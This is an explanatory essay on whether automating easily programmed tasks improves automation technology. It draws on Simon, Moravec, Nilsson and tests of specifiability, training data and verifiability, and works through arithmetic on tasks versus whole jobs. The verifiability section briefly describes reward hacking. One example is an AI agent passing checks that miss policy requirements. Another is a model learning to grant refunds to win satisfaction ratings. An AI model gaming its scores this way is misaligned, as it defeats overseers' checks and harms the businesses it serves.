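# Easily programmed jobs and how automating them could improve automation technology

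## The argument and its premises

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, has always advanced unevenly. Robots welded car bodies for decades while no robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. According to one argument, this unevenness is an advantage. People do such a wide variety of work for pay that some of it must be easy to automate, and companies automate that work first because it saves them money. The savings, data and practical know-how they gain help engineers build better machines, which can do work that earlier ones could not. If this is right, nobody has to solve the hard problems before starting on the easy ones.

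A few terms make the argument precise enough to test. A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as reconciling an invoice with the order behind it. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. A task is easy to program if people can get a machine to do it cheaply with the methods of their time, whether by writing rules or by training, which depends largely on whether anyone can state the steps or check the result at low cost. The argument then has five premises:

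1. Jobs are varied bundles of tasks.
2. Among so many different tasks, some are easy to program.
3. Automating those tasks pays, so companies do it.
4. Automating them yields feedback: money, data or know-how that makes later automation better or cheaper.
5. The resulting improvement is general, so it reaches tasks that were too hard before.

The conclusion is that automation spreads from easy jobs to hard ones.

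Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the improvements might help only with the tasks that produced them. The argument also shifts from tasks to jobs. Automating one task in a clerk's job usually changes the job without eliminating it, so the conclusion holds for whole jobs only if machines eventually take over most of their tasks.

The argument combines ideas from several writers, mainly the economist Herbert Simon, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. No well-known text contains all five premises.

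### The premises in one accounts office

Suppose a wholesaler has ten people in its accounts office. They type suppliers' invoices into the ledger, match each invoice to an order and a delivery note, chase customers who pay late, argue with suppliers over short deliveries, estimate at year end how many debts will go bad, and answer the auditors. Most of the clerks do several of these things in a week. The work in this one office is already quite varied, and the company also has drivers, buyers and warehouse staff.

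Typing in invoices is an obvious example of an easy task, and there are two ways to get a machine to do it. A programmer can write rules, such as one that finds the words "total due" and copies the number beside them into the amount column. Rules work well until a supplier puts the total somewhere else. Alternatively, an engineer can train a model, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The engineer supplies thousands of old invoices and the entries that clerks made from them, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model's output matches the clerks' entries, without anyone specifying where the total is.

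In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a procedure adjusts it according to a score, so it needs no worked examples. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explained the idea with a robot cooking beef Stroganoff. A simple robot follows a fixed sequence of steps. A more flexible one has several alternatives at each step, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly the program favours it. When the robot hits something, a separate program lowers the weights of its recent choices, and when it finishes efficiently, another program raises them. A robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping with its right hand gradually switches to its left. Moravec also expected robots to rehearse the meal many times in simulation before cooking it. AI developers now call such a simulated workplace a training environment. For the wholesaler's software, it might be a copy of the accounting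 package loaded with last year's invoices, with a point for every entry that agrees with the final books.

The wholesaler's decision depends on cost. If the clerks spend 300 hours a month typing, and software can do the same work for what the company pays for 100 of those hours, the company has a good reason to buy it. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, argued more generally that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence about costs and customers, which a successful demonstration does not provide.

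Feedback here means any way in which using automation makes later automation better or cheaper. Once the software is running, the saved wages can pay for the next project. Each misread invoice that a clerk corrects becomes a new training example. The staff learn which exceptions matter and how to connect software to an old ledger without breaking it. Much of the gain may go to the software's vendor, which sees corrections from hundreds of customers, and the wholesaler benefits from that part only if the vendor uses it to improve the product.

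The company now turns to automating the rest of the office. Matching invoices to delivery notes is close to invoice entry, so better document reading helps a great deal. It doesn't help when a dispute depends on something no document records. For example, a supplier bills for 100 boxes, the warehouse counted 94, and a clerk remembers the driver coming back later with the other six. Premise 5 requires either transfer, meaning that a trained model improves on tasks unlike those it was trained on, or some other way for gains in one place to help elsewhere. A general purpose technology is one such way. Economists use the term for a technology, such as electricity or the computer, that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further invention where people use it. If the invoice software shares its underlying model with software for hospitals and insurers, money from accounts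 offices can improve all of them, but if it is a stand-alone reader of one kind of form, the benefit stays in the accounts office.

### Simon and Moravec on starting with the easy work

The idea that one kind of machine could do any job goes back to Alan Turing, the mathematician who described the universal computer. Nilsson's (2008) lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quote Turing's remark that the "office work" of programming a single machine replaces the engineering problem of building different machines for different jobs.

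Simon wrote about that office work around 1960 and called routine work "programmed", a term management textbooks still use. In O'Reilly's *How Does a Manager Make Programmed Decisions?*, a decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a specific approach to it. For example, if a mechanic damages a customer's wheel rim, the manager replaces it at the company's expense because the shop always does. Simon expected computers to move well beyond such cases. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his forecast, from the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", that in "much less than twenty-five years" there would be the technical capability to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. Simon thought machines were perhaps a decade from matching the brain's problem-solving,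 and much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs.

The forecast failed, at least on its timetable. But Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for, which the five premises tend to conflate. He expected that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the proportion of bookkeepers would fall and the proportion of stenographers would rise, even though computers were better at both. This is the principle of comparative advantage, under which employers use machines where their lead over people is largest and people where it is smallest. Simon's essay therefore gives a reason to automate some tasks before others, but it describes no feedback loop. In the passages Langlois quotes, people make progress by writing better programs, and automating bookkeeping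 does not help automate anything else.

*Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) describes this loop and comes closest to a full statement of the argument, though only for robots. At the time about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and their makers were struggling or defunct. Moravec proposed to start with a basketball-sized "navigation head" for existing industrial vehicles: some 10,000 automated guided vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks. Income and experience from these would lead first to home vacuum cleaners at about $1,000, then to cleaning robots with arms, then to larger machines that could fetch, tidy and mow. Sales, engineering quality and capability would rise together in a "mutually reinforcing spiral", which perhaps by 2010 would produce a robot that people could program for almost any simple chore.

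Robot vacuum cleaners found a mass market in the 2000s, but the robots expected next, first with arms and then with general competence, did not follow by 2010. This is fair evidence that feedback from easy work, in the form of large sales, was not enough to bring on the harder products at anything like the expected pace. Know-how did accumulate, even from failures. Industrial customers had lost interest in earlier robots because changing a route took scarce specialists, so Moravec concluded that ordinary staff must be able to set up the machine and that it must run for six months without trouble.

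Most of Moravec's optimism, however, rested on computers rather than robots. His "single best reason" was the rising power of mass-produced computers, from about one million instructions per second in the 1970s and 1980s to nearly a billion in the late 1990s. Buyers of personal computers had paid for that increase, and robot makers got it almost free. Computing power also drives progress in a well-known image of Moravec's from 1997, which *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces. The image shows human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is the water that rises over it. The image shows varied work in order of difficulty, but computing power increases whether or not anyone makes money by automating the easier work.

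### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" of whether AI programs can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress in AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reprinted the central passage along with Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles from a public list of more than 1,500. The sample includes roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, marriage counsellor and hand packer. Nilsson answered colleagues who might object that the test was far too difficult by pointing out that humans do all of these jobs, so human-level AI must too.

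As MIRI's *What is AGI?* notes, Nilsson later relaxed the test to ask whether people could automate a job, even if no one has done so. One reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy whip making did. Later work also grades machines on paid work. For the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, researchers chose 13 tasks from six occupations and asked experts to rate AI and robots on them. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a modified Turing test that measures the ability to do useful work.

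Nilsson's list vividly illustrates premise 1, but Nilsson did not recommend working down it from easy to hard. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote Nilsson's preference for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs, over special-purpose systems built for one job after another. This casts doubt on premise 5, since builders may learn little of general use from special-purpose automation. Adams and colleagues give two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply the skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but moving its technology to insurance or call centres would have taken more reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. MIRI calls an accumulation of such systems a "Kludge AI", superhuman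 at a few tasks, terrible at most, and unable to apply what it learns in one field to another. By that reasoning, automating ten tasks with ten separate programs brings a company no nearer to automating an eleventh.

Langlois adds an economic reason to expect special-purpose machines. It is almost always cheaper to simplify the surroundings than to build a machine that copes with complicated ones. Railway companies, for example, laid tracks instead of building locomotives that could cross open country. The wholesaler could similarly require every supplier to submit invoices through a web form with fixed fields. Invoice entry would then be fully automatic, but nobody would have learned anything about reading documents. This seems to me the most awkward case for premise 5, because the automation succeeds completely but produces almost no feedback.

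The objection has limits. The wholesaler can impose a form on small suppliers but perhaps not on one much larger than itself. Special-purpose products also often share general-purpose components. Langlois allows for this in calling the computer a general purpose technology because people can so easily reprogram it, and Moravec's robots were narrow machines that ran on widely used chips. Large language models, which developers train on very broad collections of text and then adapt to many kinds of work, are also far closer to Nilsson's educable system than Deep Blue or Watson was. Where companies automate with such models, lessons from one task could at least accumulate in a model that is also used for others.

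### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who accept the argument often draw different conclusions. The weak conclusion is that automating easy work makes some later automation better or cheaper. This is true of the wholesaler if clerks' corrections improve the invoice reader and the better reader makes it worthwhile to automate matching delivery notes.

The strong conclusion is that feedback alone carries automation to all jobs. At the wholesaler, automation would have to spread from invoices to disputes, then to the auditors' work, and then to the buyers' and drivers' work, with each step drawing on what the previous steps produced. This requires self-sustaining feedback, in which each round of automation makes possible a further round at least as large. It also requires that automation spread without help from other sources, such as cheaper chips or a discovery in a university laboratory.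 Because such help could also bring machines to the hard jobs, a record of automation spreading from easy work to hard would not show that feedback alone was the cause.

Automation technology could also improve by a route that hardly needs the easy jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the worry that developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It replies that AI could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then devise a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. On that route, the easy jobs would supply only a little data near the end. By contrast, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, argues that a researcher's job depends on abilities such as acting independently and keeping track of long contexts, and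 that by the time AI has them it could do most other jobs as well. The article's claim is about where economic value will come from. It supports premise 3 by making large-scale deployment more likely, but leaves open how much that deployment would improve the technology.

Neither conclusion includes a date. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could agree with that and still hold the strong conclusion, expecting automation to take many decades to spread. Simon and Moravec did predict dates, and both were wrong. Their errors are stronger evidence against fast feedback than against feedback in general, though slower feedback is harder to distinguish from technical progress that would have happened anyway.

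## What makes a task easy to program

Premise 2, that some tasks are easy to program, is useful only if people can identify those tasks before they try to automate them. Moravec's household robots show why this is difficult. Fetching and tidying look simple because almost everyone can do them.

The wholesaler could automate invoice entry with written rules, worked examples or scored practice. Written rules require a specifiable task, meaning one whose steps someone can state. Training on examples requires enough good examples. Scored practice requires a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a program can check easily. Many tasks meet one of these requirements but not another.

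### Why human ease is a poor guide

People often do things well without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and such skill is now called tacit knowledge. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) gives the examples of recognising a face, riding a bicycle and understanding speech. A programmer who writes rules needs somebody to state them, so a task that everyone does without thinking may be impossible to program with rules.

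Moravec made the related observation in 1988, now called Moravec's paradox, that computers reach an adult's level at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they match a small child at seeing and moving. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, offers an evolutionary explanation. Evolution had much longer to refine seeing and moving than mathematics, so nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well, while mathematical ability varies a great deal. If that is right, a task feels easy when it relies mostly on abilities that evolution has already refined, and an engineer has to reproduce those abilities to automate it.

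Polanyi's point is about what people can explain, so it stops programmers who need to write rules but not those who can train a model on examples. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, but labelled photographs are plentiful, and trained models do it well. The difficulty Moravec described can remain even when engineers switch to training. Nobody can state the rules for folding a shirt either, and there are few recordings of the finger movements from which a model could learn.

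### Tasks that people can write down as rules

The best-known version of the rules test comes from the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A frequent or dull task can therefore be nonroutine. In 2003, people drove through city traffic and read handwriting on personal cheques every day, but nobody could write down rules for doing either. The economists sorted work into four groups and predicted how computers would affect each.

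| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers largely replace people. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make people more productive. |
| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers largely replace people. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

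A simple model gives precise predictions for routine work and for nonroutine analytic and interactive work. Output is Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and β is between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, computers can replace routine workers, and the pay for routine work falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour multiplies the term containing R and C, so each hour of it becomes more productive as computing gets cheaper and firms use more of it.

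To test this, Autor and colleagues combined US government descriptions of the work in each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, routine work shrank and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. On a scale where 50 is the average for 1960, routine cognitive work fell to about 44 by 1998 and nonroutine interactive work rose to about 62. Industries that adopted computers fastest shifted the most, and the shift happened among workers at every level of education. Occupations that computerised quickly also cut their routine cognitive work and added nonroutine cognitive work. In the 1960s, before most of these industries had many computers, the same comparison between industries showed only a small and statistically insignificant difference, so an older trend in those industries is less likely to explain the results.

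The line between routine and nonroutine tasks can move even if machines don't improve. Companies can simplify a machine's surroundings, as the railways did by laying tracks, and customers can accept a simpler service. Autor and colleagues note that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they couldn't verify signatures or make polite conversation while counting change.

Machines could also learn from examples to do some tasks that were hard to program with explicit rules. By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks trained this way to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Autor and colleagues acknowledged such software in a footnote but thought it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. They were right about the period they studied, but trained models later took on many more of these tasks.

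### XCON and the cost of rules

Work that can be specified can still be expensive to program. The standard example is XCON, an expert system, which is a program that applies many if-then rules drawn from human specialists. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which assembled VAX minicomputers to order from a huge range of parts. Orders often lacked a cable or included components that didn't fit together. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out the layout. One rule, for example, added a cable when an order included a disk drive without one.

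DEC began using the system in 1980. By 1986 it had handled about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and by one estimate it saved the company $25 million a year. This is a good example of premise 3, that automating easy tasks pays.

XCON was hard to maintain because DEC kept bringing out new products, and each one required changes to its rules. The system grew from several hundred rules to about 6,000 by the late 1980s, and its programmers had to change roughly half of them every year. With that many rules, a new one could interfere with old ones in ways its author hadn't foreseen. DEC eventually rebuilt the system around a stricter way of organising the rules, mainly to make it easier to maintain.

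Collecting the rules was also slow. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, and went back to ask again when the rules gave wrong results. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. Specialists can recite the manual but struggle to explain the judgement they use in cases it doesn't cover. XCON had the same limitation as Deep Blue and Watson, because most of the effort had gone into rules about DEC's own products, which were no use to a bank or a hospital.

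### Tasks that a model can learn from examples

People who train a program collect examples of a task instead of stating its steps. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell argued that this would allow many tasks based on tacit knowledge to be automated, and that it would make software cheaper to create and maintain. They listed eight conditions that made a task suitable for the methods of 2017. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, large digital collections of such pairs should exist or be possible to create, and the goal should be clear enough to measure. The task should not require dexterity, a detailed explanation of each decision, or long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense or wide background knowledge. It should also tolerate some errors and not change quickly.

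These conditions divide work differently from the 2003 table. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought that a trained system could help lawyers find documents relevant to a case but would do much worse at interviewing witnesses. Sales, which the table listed as nonroutine, looked partly suitable because companies had transcripts of thousands of online chats and knew which had ended in a purchase.

The condition about change would have been a problem for DEC too. A trained model works well only while new cases resemble old ones, so a company whose products change every month has to keep collecting examples and retraining. Spam filters cope because new spam arrives fast enough to provide fresh examples. A model that learns from people's decisions also tends to learn their mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell contrast this with a program trained on skin images and later biopsy results, which can be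 more accurate than doctors because the biopsies show who actually had cancer.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu makes a simpler distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. An easy-to-learn task, such as boiling an egg, has a reliable measure of success and a simple connection between what someone does and whether it works. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, the right action depends on many features of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu warns that early studies of AI's effect on productivity looked mostly at easy-to-learn tasks, so economists who apply their results to all work will overestimate that effect. The same caution applies to premise 5, because rapid progress on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones.

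### Tasks that a program can check

Acemoglu's line depends partly on how people can measure success, and some AI researchers now treat this as the main question. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of automation in the 1980s was whether people could specify a task, and is now whether a program can verify it. Karpathy says developers can train a model on a verifiable task by letting it practise, provided they can reset the environment for each new attempt, run a great many attempts, and score each one automatically. Otherwise, they have to hope that skill from other tasks carries over, or train the model to imitate people. Karpathy uses this to explain why models are excellent at mathematics and code but weaker at work that depends on strategy, common sense or knowledge of a particular situation.

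The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and seconds to check. A product like Instagram takes a team years to build, but anyone can see in a few minutes whether it works. By contrast, adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar division when language models checked answers. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, while checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it.

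Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is a figure of speech here, since Wei does not measure either quantity. Wei does list five things that make a task easy to verify:

- people agree on what counts as a correct answer;
- each check takes seconds;
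- a program can check many answers at once;
- the score closely tracks real quality;
- the score ranks answers from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

People can also make a task verifiable by preparing for it. For example, a programmer can write tests before fixing the code. Verifiability therefore depends partly on how much preparation people are willing to do.

A poor check can be worse than none, because training pushes the model towards whatever the check rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing automatic checks, gives the example of an agent (a model that acts in software to carry out a task) handling customers' refunds. The company's policy might require the agent to ask the customer for confirmation before paying and to report back afterwards. A check based on the instruction to make the refund can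 miss both requirements, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

Existing checks often make such mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the checks supplied with three sets of computer tasks with a more careful check developed for the study. The supplied checks passed more than 20 per cent of the attempts that the more careful check judged to have failed. *Veritas* shows that better design helps. On one set of customer-service tasks, its checks scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, against 0.73 for the strongest alternative, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

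Someone also has to check results when the machine does the real work, which can be harder than checking them in training. A developer can score a model on old X-rays because the hospital's archive includes what doctors later discovered about those patients, but that information doesn't exist yet for a patient who came in this morning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theory in which machines take over a task only when it is cheap both to produce the output and for a person to verify it. Verification becomes very expensive when the outcome takes a long time to appear. By this reasoning, some tasks that are easy to practise will stay with people, or at least under their supervision.

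### Six tasks under the three tests

The table applies the tests to six familiar tasks. The judgements are approximate, and the last column describes ordinary practice in 2026, not the best demonstrations.

| Task | Can people write the rules? | Are there examples to learn from? | Can a program check the result? | What machines do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping entry | Yes, for standard documents | Yes, years of past entries | Mostly, against orders and final accounts | Most standard entries; people handle exceptions |
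| Translation | No | Yes, huge collections of translated text | Partly, because many translations are acceptable | Most everyday translation; people revise important texts |
| Reading an X-ray | No | Yes, archived images with diagnoses | In training, yes; for a new patient, only later | Flag likely problems; a doctor usually signs the report |
| Fixing a software bug with tests | No | Yes, public code and its history of changes | Yes, by running the tests | Many fixes from start to finish; people review them |
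| Folding laundry | Only for flat items of known size | Few recordings of the hand movements | Yes, but each real attempt is slow | Fold sheets in industrial laundries; robots fold mixed clothes slowly |
| Calming an upset customer | Only scripts and refund policies | Yes, many transcripts | Poorly, through ratings and repeat custom | Answer routine complaints; staff take difficult ones |

Bookkeeping entry passes all three tests, and machines took it over early. The other five tasks fail the rules test at least in part, so anyone using only that test would have expected people to keep doing them. Translation shows how much machines can do by learning from examples, even without a good score. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report that by 2017 Facebook was using neural networks for more than 4.5 billion translations a day, long before reinforcement learning became common in language models.

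Verifiability makes the most difference in bug fixing. Developers can restore the broken program, let a model try thousands of repairs and run the tests after each one, which meets all of Karpathy's conditions. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a Spotify announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write code and only review what AI produces. That review is still useful because tests can miss part of what the programmer wanted.

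Plentiful examples haven't been enough to automate reading X-rays or dealing with upset customers. Judged by the supply of examples, reading an X-ray is much easier to program than folding a shirt, even though radiologists train for more than a decade and most people can fold a shirt. The remaining obstacle with X-rays is that a missed tumour is harmful and may go unnoticed for months. With customers, the problem is how to score the model's work, since a model that learns from satisfaction ratings may learn to hand out refunds, which calms people at the company's expense.

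Laundry comes closest to failing every test. The exception is handling flat sheets of known size, a task that can be specified and that industrial laundries automated long ago with special machines. Those machines don't help with a pile of children's clothes. A robot can practise on real clothes, but somebody has to crumple them again after each attempt. Simulation avoids that work, but simulated cloth behaves differently from real cloth.

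### Whether the tests predict anything

A manager can apply the tests before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the staff can write down the steps, whether records pair each input with the right result, and whether a program could score an attempt. This answers the objection that people call a task easy only after a machine has done it, which would reduce premise 2 to the claim that machines can do the tasks that machines can do. It is harder to know how often the answers lead to correct predictions.

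The 2003 table was right about record-keeping and repetitive assembly but wrong, in the longer run, about much of the nonroutine column. Trained models now draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, and driverless trucks carry freight on some American roads. Autor and colleagues had written that the need for explicit programmed instructions appeared to be a binding constraint "at present". Engineers have since removed that constraint by training models on examples instead.

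Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2017 that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, and named three obstacles that would protect the rest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Broady and colleagues checked the forecast for 70 occupations against employment data from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the high-risk group and 6 per cent in the moderate-risk group, and low-risk occupations did better than either. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and of switchboard operators by 47 per cent, as the forecast would suggest. But employment of roofers' helpers, one of Nilsson's examples, fell by 42 per cent, although the occupation had almost no potential for AI according to an index based on people's use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Employment also responds to pandemics and building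 cycles, so these figures are at best a weak test of what is easy to program.

The obstacles have weakened. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 per cent for people. Answering such a test is much easier than dealing with an angry customer, but in 2017 few people would have expected machines to do well on one.

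The 2017 conditions for learning from examples also have a mixed record. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were right that online customer service would suit trained systems and that robots would remain clumsy in untidy surroundings. They were too pessimistic about long chains of reasoning, since models now write large programs and prove research-level theorems. They did make an exception for games such as Go and chess, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and generate millions of automatically labeled examples. Developers later extended this exception to code and mathematics by building automatic checks, so the article contained an early form of the verifiability test.

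Other researchers used the 2017 conditions to score tasks. MIT IDE (2018), a research group on the digital economy, described results for 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations and expected machine learning to affect a different set of tasks from earlier automation. Schaal had three newer AI models score about 19,000 tasks on four features, including tacit knowledge and the amount of training data available. Their ranking correlated negatively with the 2017 scores and with two other rankings from before large language models, but it correlated at 0.72 with a 2024 ranking that used a similar method. Schaal did not check the models' scores against what machines later did, so the comparison cannot show which ranking is right, but it suggests that lists of easy tasks go out of date when the technology changes.

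Rankings are also a weak guide to what people do with the technology. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about which tasks they use AI for and found that such scores explain only part of the pattern. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use. These gaps do not prove that the tests failed, because companies may have good reasons not to automate an easy task.

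Premise 2 therefore holds in a limited form. For any given method, people can identify some of the easy tasks in advance, but they have been poor at predicting which method will come next. This matters for the argument because the number of easy tasks grew most when engineers adopted a new method. Automating bookkeeping with rules produced digital records that later helped to train models, but it did not by itself produce the training methods.

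The verifiability test is too recent to have much of a record. AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and code when Wei and Karpathy wrote, so the test partly explains progress that had already happened. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) make predictions that others can check. They had an AI model score 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, for how well developers could train AI on each one by reinforcement learning. The 43.9 per cent of tasks that need a body got zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how reliably someone can check the result and how easily a computer can simulate the setting. The index rescales the average to run from 0 to 100, so a task with 7 on every feature gets about 67.

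Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers and stonemasons scored zero because the index leaves out robots, not because robots will never do the work. Power plant operators and railway conductors scored low in earlier rankings because their jobs involve little text, but Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate them highly because instruments show quickly whether an action worked. Musicians and chief executives scored high in earlier rankings but low in this one. Among tasks that need no body, the index's correlation with the main earlier measure of exposure to language models was only 0.38, which suggests that what a language model can speed up today is fairly different from what it could learn by practice. The index relies on an AI model's opinion of each task, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that it still needs checking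 against actual automation.

The best evidence against a strict version of the test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They gave language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and asked people with experience of the work whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The tasks were open-ended and had no automatic score. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If models improved only at what a program can check, the rate should have barely risen.

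Mertens and colleagues also estimate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is close to the fastest earlier estimates, including those from easily scored software tasks. That figure makes progress on open-ended tasks look faster than it was, because success on these tasks hardly depends on length. A tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, so a moderate gain in success corresponds to a very large gain in length. The researchers also left out tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10 per cent of the time. A reader who approves an answer without edits may have missed an error, which is most likely in work that is hard to verify.

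Other expert judgements support this. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a 2025 study in which experts compared AI output with professionals' work. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 10 to 35 per cent in a year. The projects were well defined and their whole context fitted into a written request, so they too leave out much of the messiest work.

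Some of the apparent gap between verifiable and unverifiable tasks may come from how people measure progress. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that researchers build benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, around clean tasks that a computer can score quickly, so they mostly track progress where it is easy to see. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research task to 12 models released over three years. Judged as pass or fail, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but finer scoring showed steady improvement. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check could not have graded them, so the task would have looked unverifiable. To settle how much verifiability matters, someone would have to rate a set of tasks for it first and then track progress on all of them with the same kind of grading. Moreira Tomei and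 Klein Teeselink rated tasks, and Mertens and colleagues tracked progress, but neither team did both.

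## Whether a wide range of jobs must contain easy ones

According to Premise 2, people do so many kinds of paid work that some of it must be easy to program. This is nearly right for individual tasks. If there were 16,000 tasks, slightly fewer than O*NET lists, and each had only an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being easy to program, 16 would be easy on average, and the chance that none were would be about one in nine million.

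The calculation assumes that the difficulty of each task is independent of the others. If most tasks share one obstacle, their variety in other respects does little to make an easy one more likely. Drafting a legal brief, answering a customer's letter and drawing up a nursing plan are very different tasks, but for decades machines could do none of them because each involves understanding ordinary prose. A wide range of tasks therefore makes easy ones very likely but doesn't guarantee them.

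Differences between jobs make it more likely that at least one is easy to automate. But a machine that replaces a worker has to do everything the worker does, so one hard task can keep an otherwise easy job from being automated. An easy job is therefore less likely to exist when each job contains a wide variety of tasks.

### Counting tasks and counting jobs

Suppose an economy has 800 occupations of 20 tasks each, and machines can do 30 per cent of all the tasks, or 4,800 out of 16,000. The number of occupations that machines could take over entirely depends on how those 4,800 tasks are spread across the occupations.

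Suppose each job has 20 tasks, and each task has a 30 per cent chance of being easy, whatever else is in the job. The chance that all 20 tasks in a given job are easy is 0.3 to the power 20, or about 3.5 in 100 billion, so even among 800 occupations there would almost certainly be none that a machine could do entirely. Almost every job would still change. A machine could do six tasks in the average occupation and about 13 in the most affected one.

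If the tasks within a job are instead all easy or all hard, 30 per cent of occupations consist entirely of easy tasks, and machines can take over 240 of them. The technology is equally capable in both cases, and only the grouping of tasks into jobs differs.

Real jobs lie somewhere between these two cases. The table keeps the total at 4,800 easy tasks and varies how concentrated they are in a group of 80 occupations. Within each group, the chances are still independent.

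| Where the 4,800 easy tasks fall | Occupations that machines could take over entirely |
|---|---|
| Independently, across all 800 occupations | 0 |
| 80 per cent of tasks in 80 occupations, 24 per cent in the rest | About 1 |
| 95 per cent of tasks in 80 occupations, 23 per cent in the rest | About 29 |
| All tasks in 240 occupations, none in the rest | 240 |

On these assumptions, a machine that can do 80 per cent of the tasks in a group of jobs can replace the workers in about one occupation in 80. Most of the occupations can be automated only once the machine can do nearly all of the tasks.

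By the same arithmetic, if the ease of each task were independent of the others in its occupation, machines would have to be able to do about 72 per cent of all tasks before even one occupation could be expected to be fully automatable. The expected number would be about 97 at 90 per cent and about 287 at 95 per cent. Even if machines improved steadily, the number of automatable occupations would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

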